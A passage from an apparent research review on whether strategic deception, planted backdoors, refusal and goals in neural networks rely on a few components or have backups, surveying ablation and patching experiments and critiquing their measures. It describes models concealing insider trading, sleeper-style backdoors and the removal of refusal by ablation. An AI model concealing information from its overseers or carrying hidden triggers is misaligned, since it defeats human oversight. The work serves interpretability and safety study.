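They ranked the heads with gradient-based attribution patching, tried the top 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and kept the smallest set that gave a reduction of at least 50% on validation examples from the card game. Because the sizes double, the chosen set could be almost twice as large as necessary under this ranking. They then tested the same heads on new card games and on the other settings, without selecting new ones.

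This halves the probability of each token in one particular sentence. A 20-token sentence becomes about a million times less likely, but the model may write a different deceptive sentence. Merrill and Srivastava tested behaviour separately in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by steering the selected heads towards honesty for the first 50 tokens after the cut. The share of deceptive continuations fell from 63.0% to 51.9%. They regard this drop as a lower bound, because the model can commit to deception again once the steering ends.

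As a control, they replaced the same heads' activations with an average taken from deceptive sentences in unrelated reasoning traces. If the heads respond specifically to honest information, this should have a smaller effect.

| Model | Heads patched | Card game: honest source | Card game: unrelated deceptive source | Other settings: honest source | Other settings: unrelated deceptive source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
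| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 32 (4.1%) | 57.6% | 32.5% | 52.8% | 18.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 64 (3.3%) | 53.2% | 34.3% | 48.2% | 20.6% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 8 (0.8%) | 45.5% | 34.2% | 30.7% | 21.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 128 (8.3%) | 75.4% | 67.1% | 77.3% | 69.1% |

Patching random heads, including sets matched by layer, gave at most 14% in the three distilled models and 25–31% in GPT-OSS, so the choice of heads mattered in every model. Using honest activations mattered clearly in the two Qwen models but much less in the others. In GPT-OSS, activations from unrelated deceptive sentences had nearly 90% of the effect of honest ones.

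Another control added a direction pointing from honest towards deceptive activations, which should not make a deceptive sentence less likely. It had little effect in the distilled models (1–11% on average), but in GPT-OSS it lowered the token probability by 21% in the card game and 51% elsewhere. The patched heads in GPT-OSS seem sensitive to almost any disturbance.

No control patched in activations from a different deceptive continuation of the same text, which would share the topic and the deceptive plan but use other words. If those activations lowered the original sentence's probability as much as honest activations do, the heads would be carrying the sentence's wording rather than the choice between honesty and deception.

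The transfer to other settings is better evidence of a shared mechanism than the small size of the sets. The settings have little vocabulary in common, and classifiers that used only the words of the reasoning could barely predict commitment points in a new setting. Yet most of the effect of patching the card-game heads carried over on average, though in Llama it fell by a third. Patching those heads should have had little effect on the car seller if bluffing at cards and concealing a car's defects relied on separate pathways. The heads may still support firm decisions of any kind, a possibility Merrill and Srivastava leave for future work.

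Transfer also makes it less likely that a strong backup takes over in the new settings, but it does not rule one out. The patches add honest information, as Campbell and colleagues' did, so they could overpower a backup that would still work if the heads were deleted. The gradient ranking comes from the intact model, where a dormant backup has little effect, so the ranking could miss one. The search stops at a 50% reduction, so about half of the token probability remains in most models. Backups could produce that remainder, or it could come from many small contributions. Co-ablation, starting from the selected heads, could help distinguish these explanations.

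### When role-play looks like a deceptive mechanism

All five settings give the model a role and an incentive. The job candidate, for example, is told to maximize compensation, so a model that invents a competing offer may be playing a self-interested candidate. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, uses the term "emergence misattribution" for treating an aim that the prompt assigns to a character as one that the model developed independently. The deception can do harm whether or not the prompt supplied the aim, but when it did, the deception is weaker evidence about what the model would do outside the role.

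Deceptive output does not require a mechanism that selects for deception. Shkolnikov imagines a program that flips one coin to determine whether it will trade on inside information and another to determine whether it will admit doing so. A quarter of its statements describe a trade it will hide, but the effect on the listener plays no part in whether it hides a trade.

Shkolnikov adapted an insider-trading scenario from earlier research to find out what influences concealment in real models. Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B played a trading system that acts on a secret tip and then reports to its manager. The experiments compared the probabilities of an honest and a concealing answer before the model chose a token, so random sampling did not affect the results.

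The preference for hiding the tip was stronger when Amy did not already know about it and concealment could therefore work. The difference was 33 percentage points in Gemma and 13 in Qwen, which is evidence of something more than a habit of giving false answers. But the effect depended heavily on the wording of the question, falling to 8 points in Gemma and 1 point in Qwen when the question was worded negatively.

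The assigned aim explained less of the models' concealment than one might expect. Telling the models to maximize quarterly returns made them more likely to conceal information when doing so protected the gains, but also slightly more likely when doing so would forfeit them. A model that was actually pursuing returns should have become more honest in the second case. Shkolnikov treats this result as exploratory because checks on whether the models represented the payoffs correctly fell below the required standard.

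In another comparison, the prompt gave the models an aim and a reason to conceal the tip, either with or without an explicit instruction to describe the trade as the result of public analysis. Adding the instruction raised the preference for concealment by 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. Much of the deception in a scenario like this may therefore come from tactics in the prompt, although the models could also have learned such tactics in training.

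None of these experiments looked for components, but they affect how to interpret those that did. The heads found in the card game might help a model stay in character, and removing them could leave intact any deception that arises in another way. To test this, one could repeat the patching in scenarios where the other party already knows the truth. Heads that help the model mislead should matter less there, while heads that help it stay in character should matter about as much as before.

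Merrill and Srivastava do avoid another error that Shkolnikov describes, which is to ask a model afterwards what it had decided and treat the answer as proof of an earlier decision. They count what the model goes on to do. But at a commitment point, the same preceding text can lead to an honest or a deceptive sentence, depending partly on random sampling. The commitment may begin with that sentence, without any component having made the decision beforehand.

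### Removing a planted backdoor

Backdoors make the third behaviour easier to study because the researcher knows the trigger and the response it should produce. That response is fixed, whereas a model could pursue a planted objective in many ways. The response need not involve a false statement, but as with the deception that worries safety researchers, the model behaves normally until the trigger appears, so ordinary testing would not reveal the behaviour.

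Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, planted three backdoors in Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. One made the model mislabel news stories, one made it refuse every request, and one made it comply with harmful requests. To find the attention heads responsible, they averaged each head's activation over inputs with the trigger, substituted that average when the model processed inputs without the trigger, and measured how much more likely the planted response became. They report that ablating about 3% of the heads lowered the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that produce the planted response, by over 90%. They also report that combining the heads' average activations into a single vector and subtracting it at one point in the network reduced the rate to as little as 0.39%. The 2026 conference version, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, keeps the claim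 about ablation.

For the refusal backdoor, the success rate counts only answers that contain the exact sentence "I am sorry. I cannot help with that." In an independent replication on the same two models, this sentence still appeared on 74% of new triggered inputs in Qwen and 65% in Llama after 32 heads were ablated, so the reduction of over 90% does not hold for this backdoor. The apparent improvement in Llama was almost entirely a change of wording, since many answers now began "We are sorry" and about 99% were still refusals.

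Subtracting the vector worked better, but the usual measure exaggerated its success too. A stricter measure asks how many good answers the model gives to triggered inputs, compared with how many it would give without the trigger:

share restored = (good answers after removal) / (good answers expected without the trigger).

| Model | Fall in the exact refusal | Good answers after removal | Good answers expected | Share restored |
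|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 95% | 30% | 66% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 75% | 21% | 74% | 28% |

The measure also affected where the backdoor seemed to be. In Llama, subtracting the vector at layer 20 eliminated the exact sentence most effectively, but about 70% of the resulting answers were another refusal that differed from it by only a few words. Subtracting it at layer 11 produced far more good answers. A researcher who used only the standard measure would have chosen the wrong layer and concluded that the backdoor had almost no redundancy.

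The surviving refusals may come from a backup that responds to the loss of the ablated heads. Alternatively, those heads may mainly determine the wording, as the 50 neurons that Liu and colleagues ablated in Qwen3-4B seem to do for ordinary refusals, while the rest of the planted mechanism continues as before. The answers would be the same in both cases, but co-ablation could help to distinguish these cases too.

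The same caution applies to other evidence that backdoors are concentrated. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that disabling the selective attention of individual heads in key layers lowered attack success by 38–60%, depending on the trigger. Such large drops suggest that single heads matter a great deal, but the success rate does not show whether normal behaviour returned. The critical layer also moved from layer 18 to layer 4 after the researchers planted further backdoors in the same model.

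Gradient scores can also point to the wrong components. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies a backdoor that makes models switch to French. It warns that SAE features in late layers can score highly because they help produce French text, even when changing them does not control the backdoor.

Backdoors may also use components that the model needs for other purposes. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* examined language-switching backdoors planted during pretraining in models with 1 to 24 billion parameters. Of the heads that processed the trigger or normally represent the output language, 18–43% did both. Such overlap could explain why, in the replication of Yu and colleagues' experiment, ablating more heads made both models give worse answers to inputs without the trigger and start refusing some harmless requests. This damage appeared no later than any improvement on triggered inputs,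 so no number of ablated heads removed the backdoor without harming normal use.

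## Experiments on goal-directed behaviour

Strategic deception serves a further goal, so a model that can no longer deceive might pursue the same goal another way. Goals are harder to locate than refusals or lies, because no single output shows that a model has one. Most of the detailed work therefore uses small networks that play games in which the goal is a visible place on a board.

A workable definition is that a network represents a goal if part of its internal state specifies a target, and changing that part to specify another target redirects the network's behaviour across many situations. For example, an edit that brings an agent to a chosen square, whatever turns that takes, changes its goal, while one that just makes it turn left more often changes a habit.

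A plan is a sequence of future actions. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, call a plan causally represented if it passes two tests. First, a simple model m, such as a linear classifier, can predict the action at a later time k from the network's current state z and the future state s of the environment:

a(k) ≈ m(z(t), s(k)), for k > t.

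Second, changing z changes the later actions as m predicts. Passing both tests shows that the state controls behaviour, but not whether it has a backup. To find out, researchers would have to erase the goal or plan from some components and see whether the others still guide the agent.

### A network that looks for cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network with 3.5 million parameters that other researchers had trained to find cheese in a maze. Its 15 convolutional layers process an image as a stack of grids called channels. Each channel holds one number for each region of the maze. Channels are this network's closest equivalent to the components of a transformer.

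During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner region. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of about 5,000 mazes where the two paths diverged. A statistical model based on three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese. The network was more likely to pursue the cheese when the cheese was close.

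The network has 128 channels about halfway through, with 32,768 activations in total. Mini and colleagues inspected these channels visually and found 11 that track the cheese. They then replaced the activations in these 11 channels with those from another maze. At the square where the paths diverge, this changed the most likely move in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, and in 11% when it had the cheese in the same place. The unchanged moves are not necessarily evidence of backups, since the same move may lead towards both cheese locations.

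A test over all the squares of 30 mazes gave weaker results. Replacing the 11 channels changed the move probabilities by 1.26% on average when the cheese was in a random location and by 0.88% when it was in the same location. Replacing 11 random channels changed them by 0.54% and 0.60%, respectively. The cheese-tracking channels therefore seem to carry other information too.

To redirect the agent, Mini and colleagues set a single activation in one of the channels, channel 55, to +5.5. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze, but was harder to redirect to places far from its usual path to the top-right corner. They measured this with the geometric mean of the probabilities of the t moves on the direct path to the target:

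P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t).

In 13×13 mazes without cheese, P averaged 0.647 over all possible targets. Setting an activation in each of the 11 channels to +1.0 raised the average to 0.695. These figures are not success rates. If every move on a ten-step path had a probability of 0.647, the agent would follow the whole path only 1.3% of the time, though it could still reach the target after backtracking.

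Placing real cheese at the target worked better than either edit, so Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms. That is plausible, but the difference could also arise because the edits only crudely imitate the activations that real cheese produces.

They also edited all 128 channels at once. The "cheese vector" is the difference between the activations with and without cheese in the maze. In a test on 100 mazes, subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to seek the cheese, and the agent often behaved as if the cheese were hidden. Adding the vector had no effect. They made a second vector by comparing the activations for each maze with those for a version that had an open path to the extreme top-right corner. Adding this vector drew the agent towards the corner, but subtracting it did not make the agent avoid the corner. Subtracting the cheese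 vector while adding the corner vector produced both effects.

### Copies of one goal and several different goals

Mini and colleagues describe the network's goal representations as "redundant, distributed, and retargetable". They have good evidence that the cheese goal is at least partly retargetable, since changing one activation can redirect the agent. As evidence that it is distributed, they show that several channels track the cheese and that editing more of them works better than editing one, even when the single-channel edit is stronger.

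"Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network" calls the network's representation of the goal redundant because 11 of the 128 channels track the cheese. But channels that carry the same information cannot necessarily replace each other. Suppose that each of the 11 channels adds 1 to a score for the cheese's location, and the agent goes there only if the score reaches 11. Removing any one channel would then stop the agent from going to the cheese, even though the other ten still track it.

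| | Threshold of 1 | Threshold of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| All 11 channels intact | Goes to the cheese | Goes to the cheese |
| Ten channels erased | Goes to the cheese | Does not go to the cheese |
| No cheese, one channel set to 10 at a new location | Goes to the new location | Goes to the new location |

The goal is redundant only in the first case, but editing a single channel works in both. In the real network, the best edit to one channel was 5.5 times as strong as the best per-channel edit to all 11, which suggests that one channel had to be pushed harder to have the same effect as several. Erasing ten of the channels, leaving a different one each time, would show whether any single channel is enough. Subtracting the cheese vector cannot show this because it affects all the channels at that layer together.

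The network pursues two different goals, the cheese and the corner, in different situations. If an experimenter erases the cheese signal and the agent heads for the corner, its behaviour is still goal-directed, but nothing has taken over the pursuit of the cheese. The behaviour looks redundant if the experimenter counts any purposeful movement, but not if they count only trips to the cheese. The same ambiguity could arise with a language model that stops pursuing one unwanted goal and starts pursuing another.

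The network may have backup mechanisms for the corner goal, which would explain why subtracting the goal's vector had no effect. Other possible explanations are that the vector captured only part of the goal, or that the network generally tends to move up and to the right.

### Plans in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets. It cannot pull a box, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Three studies examined a type of network called a DRC, which learned to play the game by trial and error and has no built-in planning procedure. The version they studied has three layers, which run three times for each move. Unlike a transformer, it carries an internal state from one move to the next, where it can store a plan.

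Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear classifiers to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. The classifiers worked about equally well on all three layers, so the plan can be read from each one. The researchers then edited one layer at a time to try to make the agent take a long route instead of a short one. They added the classifier's pattern for "never" along the short route and its pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. As a control, they used random patterns.

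| Layer edited | Agent walked the long route | Random patterns | Agent pushed the box along the long route | Random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

An edit to any one layer could therefore override the plan in the other two. This is some evidence against strong, independent backups, but it is limited. The layers feed into each other and the researchers repeated part of the edit at every move, so the new plan could have spread between layers. The edits worked less well when they left the short route alone, especially for the agent's own path. Bush and colleagues changed plans but did not ablate parts of them, so their results do not show whether a plan would survive in two layers if it were removed from the third.

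In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues ran similar tests on harder levels. Their classifier predicted at least 90% of box movements 50 steps ahead. Editing the plan in all three layers at once at a box's current square changed the box's direction as intended 49.3% of the time. The rate rose to 82.5% when they tried every alternative direction and counted a success if any of them worked without creating an obvious dead end. Editing the agent's own direction worked only 7.1% of the time.

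Once the network was no longer forced to follow a bad plan, it usually formed a better one. The network receives the whole board at every move, so it could work out a plan again even if it stored the plan in only one place. Its recovery is therefore not clear evidence of self-repair.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) came closest to a partial ablation in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They found that 59 of the network's 96 channels represent future movements of the boxes or the agent. To erase the stored plan, they set these channels' values from the previous step to zero and let the network recompute them from the board. This lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 lowered it by 41.3%, and erasing the 37 channels that do not represent paths lowered it by 10.5%.

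If every path channel contributed equally and the losses added up, erasing 37 of the 59 would lower the solve rate by about 36%. If the channels could replace each other, the loss should be much smaller. The actual loss was slightly larger than 36%, so the remaining 22 channels did not preserve the plan well enough to solve the levels.

However, removing channels at random is not a good test of whether particular channels back each other up. It can remove most of the channels for one direction while leaving those for another, and a plan that has lost its upward moves will fail even if the other directions have spare copies. Small errors can also add up to a failure, because a level counts as solved only if all four boxes reach their targets. A better test would erase all but one of the channels for a single direction and check whether the classifier could still decode the plan.

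Even channels for the same direction can have different functions, so counting channels alone could overstate redundancy. The network has between three and six channels for pushing boxes in each direction, some for moves in the near future and others for later moves. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second move until the first is done, and then a short-term channel takes over.

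The plan also passes through a bottleneck of four channels, one for each direction, which collect the next move and pass it to the part of the network that selects the action. Editing these channels changed the agent's move as intended 99.7% of the time, compared with 88.1% for the channels that represent box and agent movements. Disabling the four channels should stop the agent from carrying out its plan, but the plan could remain upstream.

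Goal-directed behaviour can also survive the loss of a plan without any duplicate components, because the network can switch to an alternative route. When two routes are equally good, the network represents both until the slightly stronger one suppresses the other. If a route runs into a wall, a negative signal travels back along it and lets an alternative grow. The agent can then reach the same target by another route, using the same channels.

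### Goals in language-model agents

The most comparable experiment on a language model is by Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They asked GPT-OSS-20B to move to a goal square on a grid supplied as text. A small neural network trained on the model's activations could recover the approximate positions of the agent and the goal.

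They then moved the agent or the goal to create a second version of each grid that called for a different move, and patched activations from one version into the other. Patching a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 runs, which covered three layers and four sets of tokens. Patching all the layers together did change it, at least at the grid tokens and just before the action. In a control where both versions called for the same move, patching left the move unchanged in all 144 runs.

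Arghal and colleagues conclude that the information behind the move is distributed across layers. The result would also fit redundancy, in which unpatched layers or tokens supply the original information. A less interesting explanation is that the model reasons in text before it moves, so the original answer may already be in its reasoning by the time it acts. The latest of the three layers is also at or near the end of the network, where a change to one token has little chance of affecting later ones. Patching pairs of layers, or every layer except one, would help show how many copies of the information are enough to produce the original move.

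The model also moved towards objects that looked like goals. It picked up a useless key in 17% of the trials that included one, and 75% of its inefficient moves in that setting were towards the key. As with the cheese and the corner, this suggests a second influence on behaviour rather than a backup for the first.

In these experiments, the goal comes from the prompt. Audits of models trained to have hidden behaviours are closer to the safety concern, because the model has learned the behaviour and the auditor has to discover it. *AuditBench* (2026) gives an automated auditor descriptions of the most active SAE features at one layer of Llama 3.3 70B. The descriptions can hint at what the model is hiding, but a list of active features does not show how many of them the behaviour needs.

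*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) comes closer to counting the features related to a behaviour. For versions of a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model with trained quirks, it ranks up to 150 SAE features by their activation, or by how much that activation increased during training, and measures what share of them relate to the quirk. According to its subtitle, interpretability depends strongly on how the model was trained, which fits the finding that training changes how well refusal survives ablation. But a high share of relevant features does not show whether those features can replace each other, or even whether they cause the quirk.

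### From small games to language models

There is very little evidence on goals. Only the 2025 Sokoban study erased part of a plan and left the rest, and it measured how many levels the agent solved instead of checking whether the plan was still there. The maze experiments edited the cheese-tracking channels individually and in groups, but did not erase some to test whether the others were enough.

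Results from these games may not carry over to language models. The maze and Sokoban networks are much smaller, with a few million parameters or fewer, and each learned a single task. Their channels are also laid out like the board, so researchers can read and edit the representation of a target at an obvious location. A goal such as gaining a user's trust has no such location, and a language model may represent it with components that also serve many other purposes.

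A language model agent can also write its goal in its reasoning or notes and read it again later, even if an experimenter has erased the goal from the activations at an earlier token. This text is a backup outside the network's components, so an experiment on activations alone would miss it.

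## Whether the results can be compared

The experiments on benchmark tasks, refusal, lying and goals used different models, removed different parts of them and measured success in different ways. The table gives a main figure from each line of work and the choices behind it. In the last column, "partly" means that researchers measured or removed some possible backups without showing whether those could sustain the behaviour alone.

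| Behaviour | Study | Model | Unit | Intervention | Search | Criterion and result | Backups tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Gong and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Heads | Zero ablation | Earlier manual study | Margin between two names falls from 2.57 to 2.29 | Yes |
| Factual recall | McGrath and colleagues | 7B Chinchilla-family model | Whole layers | Resample ablation | None (every layer in turn) | Later layers offset about 70% of the lost logit | Partly |
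| Animacy | *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* | GPT-2 small and three larger models | Connections | Ablation | Ranking of connections | Losing 20 connections cuts faithfulness below 0.1 | Yes |
| Refusal | Yu and colleagues in *SafeEvo* | Llama-3-8B | Rows of MLP weights | Zero ablation | Trained mask | Refusals fall from 48% to 0% | No |
| Refusal | Siu and colleagues | Four models | Attention and MLP layers | Removing one direction from outputs | Greedy elimination | 28–48% of components give 88–101% of the full effect on harmful answers | No |
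| Refusal | Prakash and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | SAE features | Zero ablation | Pruning | Harmful answers on 33% of prompts | Partly |
| Lying on instruction | Huan and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Heads | Zero ablation | Greedy, one head at a time | Losing 12 heads returns the error rate to the honest level | No |
| Strategic deception | Merrill and Srivastava | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Heads | Patching in honest activations | Gradient ranking | 32 heads cut a sentence's token probability by 57.6% | No |
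| Seeking cheese | Mini and colleagues | Maze network | Channels | Patching from another maze | Visual inspection | 11 channels change the next move in 40% of mazes | No |
| Planning in Sokoban | Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) | DRC network | Channels | Zeroing stored values | Channels that represent paths | Erasing 37 of 59 lowers levels solved by 41.3% | Partly |

No two rows for different behaviours match. The closest pair is IOI and lying on instruction, where both teams set attention heads to zero, but they chose the heads differently. Huan and colleagues chose each of their 12 heads, out of 1,024, with the previous ones already removed, so the set may include backups. The three name movers in GPT-2 small are a hand-picked set that leaves the backups out. Removing the 12 heads ends lying, while removing the name movers barely affects GPT-2 small's performance on IOI, but because the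 sets were chosen differently, these results don't show that lying is less redundant.

### Studies that come close

We found no study that measures backups for both a benchmark task and a safety-relevant behaviour in the same model with the same method. Liu and colleagues came closest. They applied the same neuron search to eight behaviours in Qwen3-4B, but did not test whether the behaviours that survived ablation had backups.

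In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) looked for the connections in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that rebuild its activation along known directions for refusal and sycophancy. For refusal, 699 of 260,956 possible connections recovered 99% of that activation. They tested two directions for sycophancy. One needed 16,451 connections to pass their 85% standard, and the largest circuit they tried for the other, with 14,656 connections, recovered only 77%.

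Two safety-relevant behaviours can differ more than twentyfold in circuit size within one model. Part of the gap may come from the different baselines. For refusal, the researchers removed the direction throughout the model, while for sycophancy they substituted the value from a prompt that asked for a non-sycophantic answer. They did not include a benchmark task or look for backups.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) reports that the same attention heads rank highest for sycophancy and for lying about facts in all 12 models tested. Zeroing these heads weakened the models' resistance to pressure from users, but Gemma-2-2B judged facts about as accurately as before (70%, against 69%). The researchers applied the same intervention to a safety-relevant behaviour and a factual task, but they selected the heads for sycophancy and lying, so the factual task may never have depended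 on them.

A fourth comparison uses recurrent-depth models, which run the same layers several times before answering. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) found that cutting one model to two loops lowered a measure of refusal to 78% of its usual value, but the model could still tell harmful from harmless requests as well as before. Refusal clearly fell faster than task ability in only one of three models. Running fewer loops shortens the whole computation, so this does not show whether any component can replace another.

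### Breadth of prompts

IOI prompts nearly all have the same form, whereas tests of refusal mix many kinds of request. A circuit that covers more kinds of prompt will usually be larger, even if it has no backups. Suppose that refusing each of ten kinds of request uses 20 heads, and that 10 of these are the same for every kind. The circuit for all ten kinds then has 10 + 10 × 10 = 110 heads. Removing the 10 heads that only one kind uses would end refusals of that kind, but the model would still refuse the other 90% of requests. Refusal would look robust even though no other heads had taken over the work of the missing ones.

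Tracing each prompt separately avoids this inflation, but circuit sizes still differ widely. In Gemma-2 2B, *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* reports an average of 87 nodes per prompt for IOI and 8 for a task about gendered pronouns, where a node is a component at one token position. Benchmark tasks can thus differ about tenfold in the same model and with the same method. Component counts can also miss differences between circuits. In the paper's tests of IOI in several languages, the circuits shared many components, but the signals passing between them were often specific to one language.

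Broad tasks can have large circuits even when they have nothing to do with safety. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) found larger and less modular circuits for natural-language tasks than for algorithmic ones. In Llama-7B, the circuit for factual questions had 312 nodes, and the circuit for WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, had 487.

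How much varied prompts inflate a circuit also depends on the units used. Li and Subramani found that about 89% of a typical example's circuit recurred in at least half of a task's examples when the units were attention heads and MLP layers, but only 4% did when they were neurons. Pooling varied prompts should therefore enlarge a neuron circuit much more than a circuit of heads and MLP layers.

Pooling also affects refusal directions. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) compared refusals across formats such as translation and rephrasing. Pooling the formats made the separation associated with refusal look larger than it was within a single format, because the pooled measurement also included differences between the formats.

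### Refusal rates and margins

Most refusal studies count refusals, while the IOI studies measure a margin. Suppose a model refuses whenever its refusal score exceeds a threshold, and every harmful prompt scores 5 above that threshold. Removing a component that contributes 3 leaves a margin of 2, so the model still refuses every prompt even though no other component has made up for any of the loss. With a narrower margin, the model can stop refusing even though other components have made up for some of the loss.

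| | Wide margin, no repair | Narrow margin, half repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Margin before removal | 5 | 1 |
| Contribution of the removed part | 3 | 3 |
| Loss offset by other components | 0 | 1.5 |
| Margin after removal | 2 | −0.5 |
| Refusal rate after removal | 100% | 0% |

A threshold can even make two parts look like backups for each other when they are not. Suppose the model with the wide margin has two parts that each contribute 3. Removing either one leaves a margin of 2, and removing both leaves −1, so refusal survives each single ablation and fails after the joint one. The pairwise interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 when measured by refusal rate, as it would be for two interchangeable heads, but 6 − 3 − 3 = 0 when measured by the margin, because the contributions add up.

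Margins can also mislead if the chosen tokens do not capture the behaviour. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu ablated the 3,000 highest-ranked connections in their refusal search. The average log-odds of refusal at the end of the prompt fell from 4.9 to −9.7, which corresponds to odds of about 17,000 to 1 against refusing. But the model refused 20% of the requests when it wrote full answers. Some refusals may begin with words that the log-odds do not count, or come later in the answer.

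The choice of measure matters even on ordinary text. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, ablated a group of attention heads in Pythia 1B and compared the damage with that from ablating random groups. The damage was about 2 standard deviations above the random average when measured by the model's loss, but more than 52 when measured by the correct token's logit. Xu suggests that redundant later pathways limit the effect on the loss. Xu used only five random groups, so the standard deviations are uncertain.

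### Ablation methods

Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, limited the damage caused by misleading replacement values by replacing each component's output with the constant that did the least damage. For the median component on IOI, this optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resample ablation. A component can therefore look nine times as important under zero ablation as under optimal ablation, and the extra damage could make a redundant component seem necessary.

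Ahmad and colleagues describe the same problem in terms of dose. Zero, mean and resample ablation each remove a different amount of a component's signal, and the amount varies by prompt, so two studies that both report "ablating" a component may have weakened it by different amounts.

Mean ablation can make a component look dispensable for refusal even if nothing else could replace it. Harmful prompts all call for a refusal, so averaging over them keeps the signal to refuse, whereas averaging over IOI prompts with different names removes the information about which name is right. An optimal constant can also supply the refusal signal if the test includes only harmful prompts. The prompts used to calculate either replacement should therefore include harmless requests as well.

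Results also depend on whether researchers ablate components or connections. Ablating the heads outside the IOI circuit gives a faithfulness of 87%, but ablating the connections outside it gives nearly 150%. In tests by Makou and colleagues, keeping every outgoing connection of a circuit's components, instead of only the selected connections, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

### Different circuits for one mechanism

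Finding several circuits for refusal would not show that refusal has several mechanisms. Makou and colleagues extracted their 75 copying circuits from prompts with rarer or more common tokens. Connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa, even though the circuits looked specialized. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. As a check, the researchers trained small models to follow two different rules, and the same tests correctly detected separate mechanisms.

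Yu and colleagues' refusal circuits have not passed a test of this kind. Independent searches on one version of Llama-3-8B gave circuits that overlapped by 26%. But when each search started from the circuit found at the previous stage of safety training, the overlap was 78–98%, even though the model had changed between stages. Overlap therefore depends heavily on where the search starts.

The measured overlap between circuits also depends on the search method. Li and Subramani found that two methods gave circuits that overlapped by an average of 23% for the same task, while one of those methods gave circuits that overlapped by 56% for two different tasks. Low overlap between refusal circuits is therefore weak evidence of redundancy unless removal tests show that one circuit can replace another.

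### Model and architecture

Different models can implement even the same benchmark task differently. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compared IOI in three models with about a billion parameters. Ablating heads that attend to the previous token lowered performance by 82 percentage points in Pythia but raised it by 6 in OLMo. A comparison between IOI in GPT-2 small and refusal in Llama therefore mixes differences between behaviours with differences between models.

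Methods may not transfer between architectures either. Xu grouped attention heads that tend to focus on the same inputs, then ablated the groups. This did the expected damage in two dense models, which use all their MLP weights on every token. In OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its MLP subnetworks, the heads showed a statistically clear grouping pattern, but ablating the group improved the model's predictions. OLMoE is only one such model, but some of the evidence on refusal, deception and goals comes from GPT-OSS-20B, which is also a mixture-of-experts model.

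Training can change circuit size without changing the task. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) retrained eight models to concentrate four benchmark tasks in fewer connections. At comparable accuracy, the resulting circuits were on average 8.1 times smaller than those a standard search found in the original models. The reduction was 17.7-fold for IOI but only 2.7-fold for completing Python documentation. Models usually learn refusal in fine-tuning and IOI in pretraining, so their circuits for the two could differ in size because of this difference in training, even if safety relevance has no effect.

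### A matched test

A fair comparison would use one model, preferably a dense one that answers without a chain of thought, and one set of units, such as attention heads and MLP layers. It would also include broad harmless behaviours, to separate the effect of safety from the effect of breadth.

| | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | IOI, or one kind of factual question | Choice of programming language or answer format |
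| Safety-relevant | Refusing one kind of request, or lying about one topic | Refusing varied requests, or lying about varied topics |

Within each column, the prompts should have equal numbers of topics and sentence patterns. Narrow refusal seems feasible to study. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) searched for a separate circuit for each of five harm categories in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Editing weights within those circuits gave refusal rates 20 percentage points higher, on average, than the same kind of edit to the lowest-ranked weights.

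Harmless controls such as programming language matter because redundancy that appears to be in the model may be partly in the prompt. *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs* (2026) found that when prompts made the language explicit, removing the circuit left accuracy at 100% and barely changed the next-token score. The same result for refusal would look like strong redundancy, but the likely reason here is that the prompt contained many clues to the language. A matched test should therefore also make the number of clues in each prompt as similar as possible. Answer format is a useful second control because, like refusal, it often comes from fine-tuning.

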